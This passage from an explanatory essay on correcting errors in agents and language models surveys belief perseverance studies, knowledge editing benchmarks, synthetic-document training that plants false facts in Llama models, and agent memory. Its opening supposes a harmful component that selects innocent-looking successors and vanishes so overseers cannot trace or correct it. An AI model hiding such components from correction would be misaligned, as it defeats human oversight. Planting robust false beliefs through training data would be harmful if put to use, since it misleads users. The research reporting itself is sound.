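He found two serious faults in it. First, the method for turning feedback into changes was fixed, so the system could not learn that it had misunderstood earlier feedback. Second, a harmful component at the start could select successors that were harmful but looked innocent, and then disappear. People would find no trace of the original component in the finished system, and correcting its successors would not teach the system to avoid whatever had selected them.

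The proposal also depends heavily on the people giving the feedback. When judging at very abstract levels, people often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. A system that had learned a roughly adequate idea of being helpful might not need correct standards at every level above that.

In "Complete Feedback", a later post in the series, Demski returns to logical inductors and suggests that the person training the system should be able to add any trader to its market. Since a new trader can cancel another's trades, the trainer could then correct any part of the system's reasoning. Demski calls this necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the trainer still has to recognise which traders are harmful. The system may also work around a correction that makes its predictions less accurate, since it continually adjusts itself to predict better.

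If every part of a system is open to correction, the system doesn't need an infallible judge, but the corrections won't necessarily improve it. If its starting methods are bad enough, it may misinterpret good feedback and make those methods worse as a result.

### Where the agent could stop

Suppose an agent's only fault is that it loses minus signs when it calculates. It lost one in the calculation that led it to believe a, and then someone showed it a counterexample. If it checks a by repeating the calculation, it loses the same minus sign and gets a again. Any proposal for ending the regress therefore has to handle cases where the fault is in the process the agent uses to find errors.

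The agent could protect a core of beliefs that it never doubts, as in screened revision. If the core includes "my calculations are sound", the agent will never find the fault in them, so a smaller core is safer. Elga's exemption protects only a rule about how to respond to evidence of bad reasoning, so the agent can still come to distrust its arithmetic. But the rule will not help if the agent needs a calculation with minus signs to recognise such evidence.

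A second person who doesn't drop minus signs can find the agent's sign error at once. In Christensen's account, another thinker's opinion can act as a check on one's own because it comes from someone else's reasoning. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%, but if their mistakes have a common cause, such as a shared faulty library, they may miss the same 20%. The agent must also decide whom to ask and whether to believe the answer. A faulty agent may still manage this because it is much easier than redoing the calculation, but an agent that judges advisers by whether they agree with its own results will reject an adviser who could correct it.

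The agent could stop checking once it expects further checks to take more effort than they are worth. This ends the regress in practice without requiring anything to be beyond doubt, and it suits an agent whose remaining doubts don't favour revising in any particular direction. But the faulty agent will probably stop too soon, because each time it recalculates a, it finds no error and sees little point in going on. It would do better to decide in advance how much to check, or to let someone else decide, just as Aisha could choose before take-off the altitude at which she will stop trusting her own arithmetic.

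Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, thinks that a reasoner with non-fatal flaws should examine them the way it examines anything else. It should spend most of its time on questions about the world, less on its own reliability, and very little on how well it judges that reliability. At each level, it applies the skills it already has, compares its expectations with what happens, and adjusts accordingly.

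He gives an example from his own work. A colleague, Anna Salamon, advised him to try out an improvised lesson on the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something only because one has already invested in it. He insisted on writing a careful script first, which took about two months, and the lesson failed when someone taught it. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them to trust when they disagreed, and became more hesitant to overrule her.

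This method could work for the agent that loses minus signs. It may never see the mistake in a calculation, but it can notice that its predictions fail whenever they involve negative numbers, and stop relying on those predictions. But it must be able to observe the outcomes without doing the same kind of calculation. If it used its own arithmetic to decide whether a prediction had failed, it would record a success every time.

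Yudkowsky also argues against the opposite mistake of judging oneself only as a member of some broad class. Many people who are dreaming do not know it. Someone who considered only this, and ignored the particulars of her present experience, would have to assign a probability of about one third to being asleep now. Similarly, the figure for pilots at Aisha's altitude is a reason for doubt only until she has more specific evidence. If a working sensor shows that her blood oxygen is normal, she can trust her fuel calculation again. Feeling clear-headed would not justify this, because she would feel that way with or without hypoxia.

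The agent can therefore correct even the judgement it uses to find errors, if it receives some evidence that the fault hasn't distorted and can still use it. A counterexample, another person's calculation or a failed prediction may be enough. If the fault affects how the agent interprets all of these, no rule it applies to itself will reliably lead it to the error, and someone else has to repair the fault.

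## Checking how far the correction has reached

Once an agent has made a correction, it can ask itself questions to find out whether the correction went far enough and whether it stopped in time. A finished correction should pass four tests:

1. The false belief is gone, and the agent cannot derive it again.
2. Whatever rested only on the false belief is gone too.
3. Beliefs with independent support remain.
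4. Unrelated beliefs are unchanged.

To try all four on the checker, the example needs a consequence of a and a second support for b. Suppose the agent has inferred a further result e from a, and has also proved b by hand. If m is the belief that this proof is correct, its base is

{s, s→a, s→b, s→c, a→e, m, m→b, d}.

The agent then learns ¬a. The local correction drops s→a, and the deep one drops s.

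| Test | Question | Right answer after the local correction | Right answer after the deep correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is a true? | No | No |
| 2 | Is e true? | No opinion | No opinion |
| 2 or 3 | Is c true? | Yes | No opinion |
| 3 | Is b true? | Yes | Yes, because of the proof by hand |
| 4 | Does the library close at six? | Yes | Yes |

The right answer about c depends on which belief the agent blamed, because c rested on s but not on a. The questions therefore test only whether the agent carried through the correction it chose, not whether it blamed the right belief.

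An agent can answer some of these questions correctly even after a very bad correction. An amnesic agent is right about a and e but has no opinion on b or the library. An agent that removes a from its conclusions but keeps both s and s→a answers the first question correctly at first, then later derives a again. The false result can also return after a proper local correction. The agent still trusts the checker, so if it reruns the checker on a and a passes again, it has the same grounds for s→a as before. The first question is worth repeating after such a rerun.

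With eight sentences, anyone can work out the right answers by hand. This may be impractical for large bases, since Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all cases. A tester can then only check a sample of questions. Nobody can list the base beliefs of a person or a language model, so experimenters plant a false belief themselves in order to know what it was based on.

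### People who keep a belief after losing the evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried an unfamiliar task of telling things apart and received false feedback that they had succeeded or failed. The experimenters then explained that they had chosen the feedback at random beforehand. A participant who accepted this explanation could no longer treat the feedback as a reason to think herself good or bad at the task.

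The participants nevertheless largely kept their first impressions of how well they had done and how able they were. In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues found that observers who watched and overheard both the feedback and the explanation also largely kept their first impressions of the participants. The correction spread too little and fails the second test, as it would if the checker's agent accepted that the checker was unsound but went on believing c.

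Debriefing worked better when the experimenters also discussed how such impressions persist after their evidence is discredited. This fuller debriefing was generally enough to remove the participants' false beliefs about themselves. Harman relied on findings of such persistence when he argued that people don't keep track of their reasons. But the fuller debriefing suggests that people can withdraw a dependent belief if someone draws their attention to the problem.

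Beliefs may persist partly because people find new support for them before the correction arrives. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave participants two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of the relationship. The experimenters then revealed that the case studies were fictitious. Participants could still believe the theories afterwards, and Anderson and colleagues traced part of this persistence to the explanations.

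Explanations of this kind make the third test harder to apply. Suppose a participant wrote that bold people act faster in a fire. Her reason doesn't mention the case studies, so it looks like independent support, and she seems entitled to keep her belief. But she looked only for reasons in favor of boldness, because the false case studies pointed that way. If she had read the opposite case studies, she might just as easily have written that careful people make fewer fatal mistakes. A tester should also ask whether the agent would have found the second support without the error. A truth maintenance system wouldn't detect this dependence unless someone had recorded what prompted the search as well as what it found.

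### Changing one fact in a language model

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights. Researchers in knowledge editing try to change a single fact, either by adjusting some of the weights or by adding text to the prompt, and then question the model. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets three conditions for a successful edit:

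- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the original question.
- **Generality:** it gives consistent answers to rephrased questions and to questions whose answers logically depend on the fact.
- **Specificity:** it answers questions about unrelated facts exactly as before.

These conditions correspond roughly to the first, second and fourth tests. They include no separate condition for beliefs with independent support. As with Parikh's axiom (P), someone first has to decide which facts are unrelated.

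#### The first tests of consequences

Early evaluations mostly checked the edited fact itself and some unrelated ones. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added questions about what follows from the edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also say that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and should include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still say that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister and give the same answer as before about who his mother is.

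Cohen and colleagues tried three weight-editing methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, even though they counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

The edits spread both too little and too far. On GPT-2, the smallest of these models, the three methods gave 27% to 39% accuracy on logical consequences of the edit. The model also kept only 34% to 39% of its previously correct answers on other facts about the same subject, which the edit should have left alone. Cohen and colleagues also sorted samples of 200 failures. With the ROME editing method, the old answer survived in 21% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model responded that it did not know, or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

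Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and GPT-3 reached 78% to 90% this way. But the benchmark provides little evidence about distant facts. Cohen and colleagues note that giving a model a new capital for France should not alter its answer about the population of Poland, but say they did not check this.

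Later papers describe both failures in more detail. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edits do worse the more logical steps separate the question from the edited fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) cites a finding that unwanted changes tend to affect facts whose internal representations resemble that of the edited fact. But resemblance is a poor guide to which facts depend on the edited one. For example, a false result about triangles may resemble another triangle result that doesn't depend on it more closely than it resembles one of its own consequences in another field.

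#### A Bayesian standard

For many edits, nobody knows exactly how the model's other beliefs should change. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, for example, it is unclear how likely it should then think it is that the species is venomous. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by writing a program that generated sentences about an invented world, where the properties of named people and things were linked in known ways. For instance, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. The researchers trained a small language model on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the exact probabilities that a rational agent should have after each edit.

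One edit changed where a certain Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's answer did not change to match. Across all the edits that should have changed a downstream answer like this, the model always gave the new answer to the edited question but gave the right downstream answer only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on questions about other people and things hardly changed, going from 91% to 90% on the same kind of question and staying at 98% on the other kind.

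The model had only 83 million parameters and had not learned basic logic, so a larger one might do better. Hase and colleagues also object that most tests replace true answers with false ones. Earlier work found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake, so success in these tests may overstate how well an editing method corrects errors. A failure may also be due to the model rather than the editing method, because the model may be unable to keep its answers consistent or may be reproducing the views of the many people who wrote its training text.

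### How deeply a planted fact takes hold

Newer methods spread a change much further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally use 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct editing of the weights, and further training on 40,000 varied documents that another model had written as if the claim were true.

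To see how far the claim had spread, the researchers set tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing the code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing did badly, as in the earlier tests. With either the prompt or the documents, models applied the claim in these tasks, unless it was one of the most blatant falsehoods. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

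The variety of the documents mattered most for this wider spread. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well but used it much less in indirect reasoning. Someone who asked only direct questions would have missed the difference.

#### Trying to dislodge it

In the same experiments, Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that their training had just included something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. Like the warning to the pilot Aisha, this challenge casts doubt on how the model reached its answer without supplying the right one. It lowered agreement with the planted claims only slightly. The models also kept most of the claims through a four-turn debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. Models given the claims only in a prompt abandoned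 them much more often.

More reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues varied the reasoning length of Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text). The model switched between the true and false claims partway through in at most 10% of cases, and on plausible topics it more often switched from the true claim to the false one. The planted claims were at least as robust in larger models as in smaller ones. The correction spread too little in all these tests, though the model often had only its own knowledge and an opponent's arguments to draw on. A user who could show it a reliable source might do better.

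A model can also reject a claim in one setting and rely on it in another. The model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. A tester who only asked it to criticise such texts would have concluded that the error was gone.

In a simpler version of the training, models also brought up the planted topic where it did not belong. One model had learned a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. It mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing in ordinary web text and starting each planted document with a fixed label, but the final models still raised the planted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

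### When a supporting premise disappears

Updating is easier for a model that reads its premises in the prompt, because its weights don't have to change. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) gave small models a set of premises and a question, then changed one premise and asked the question again. The change added support, removed support, introduced a fact that defeated the conclusion, or added something irrelevant. The fourth and fifth columns below count only cases where the first answer was right.

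| Model | Right before the change | Right after the change | Kept an answer that should have changed | Changed an answer that should have stayed | Answered "uncertain" after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The two larger Qwen models corrected too little. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the change added support, and always wrong when it removed support or defeated the conclusion. The second test requires withdrawing old conclusions, which this model could not do. Phi-4-mini did better, but sometimes changed an answer for no reason.

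Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every question after the change. That was correct whenever a conclusion had lost its support, so the model would have scored perfectly on a test of only such cases. Questions about beliefs that should remain reveal this kind of failure, as they do with the amnesic agent.

These percentages come from only 30 cases for the two smallest models and a different set of 20 for the others. Dhanda also had the models pick a label without reasoning first. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, but they show why a benchmark should report the two kinds of error separately.

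### Memories that store probabilities

Many AI agents keep notes outside the model, and these notes can preserve errors too. Suppose an online service fails to respond several times because it is temporarily overloaded. The agent writes down that the service is broken, stops using it, and so never sees evidence that it works. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-reinforcing error. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a probability for each, and shows the agent all of them.

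If an observation supports a stored conclusion with strength Δ, BeliefMem raises its probability p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. With p at 0.7 and Δ at 0.5, the new value is 0.85, and a second such observation raises it to about 0.93. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, p drops to 0.25. The values for rival conclusions need not add up to 1, and a language model estimates the strength of each observation, so Liao and colleagues treat them as confidence scores rather than exact probabilities.

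In a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent completed 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, but only 28.7% when the memory kept just the most likely conclusion on each point. It completed 51.8% when the memory kept all the conclusions but hid their probabilities, so most of the gain came from keeping the alternatives. The best competing memory system reached 54.0%, so BeliefMem's lead over it was much smaller than its lead over the version that kept only one conclusion.

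Liao and colleagues also tested correction directly, using 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high in memory and the right one did not appear among the results. They then supplied a mix of accurate and misleading observations over ten updates. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stored single conclusions, and took 4.75 updates on average.

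The drop to 0.25 probably helps with such corrections, but it does not depend on how much evidence supported the old conclusion. A conclusion at 0.99 after dozens of confirmations and one at 0.7 after a single observation both fall to 0.25. One misleading report can therefore make BeliefMem overcorrect the conclusion it concerns, even if that conclusion was well supported. By contrast, the Bayesian agent that had confirmed 49 of the checker's verdicts hardly changed its opinion of the checker after one error.

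Beyond that point BeliefMem corrects too little, because an observation changes only the conclusions that answer the same question. Suppose the checker's agent used BeliefMem and had stored a, b, c, e and s as answers to separate questions. The report that a is false would lower a to 0.25 and leave the other four unchanged. The agent would still believe e, which it had inferred from a, so it would fail the second test even after a local correction. It also could not make the deep correction until it received an observation about the checker itself. BeliefMem keeps references to the observations behind each entry, so a program could use them to find everything that came from the checker, but the update rule does not do this.
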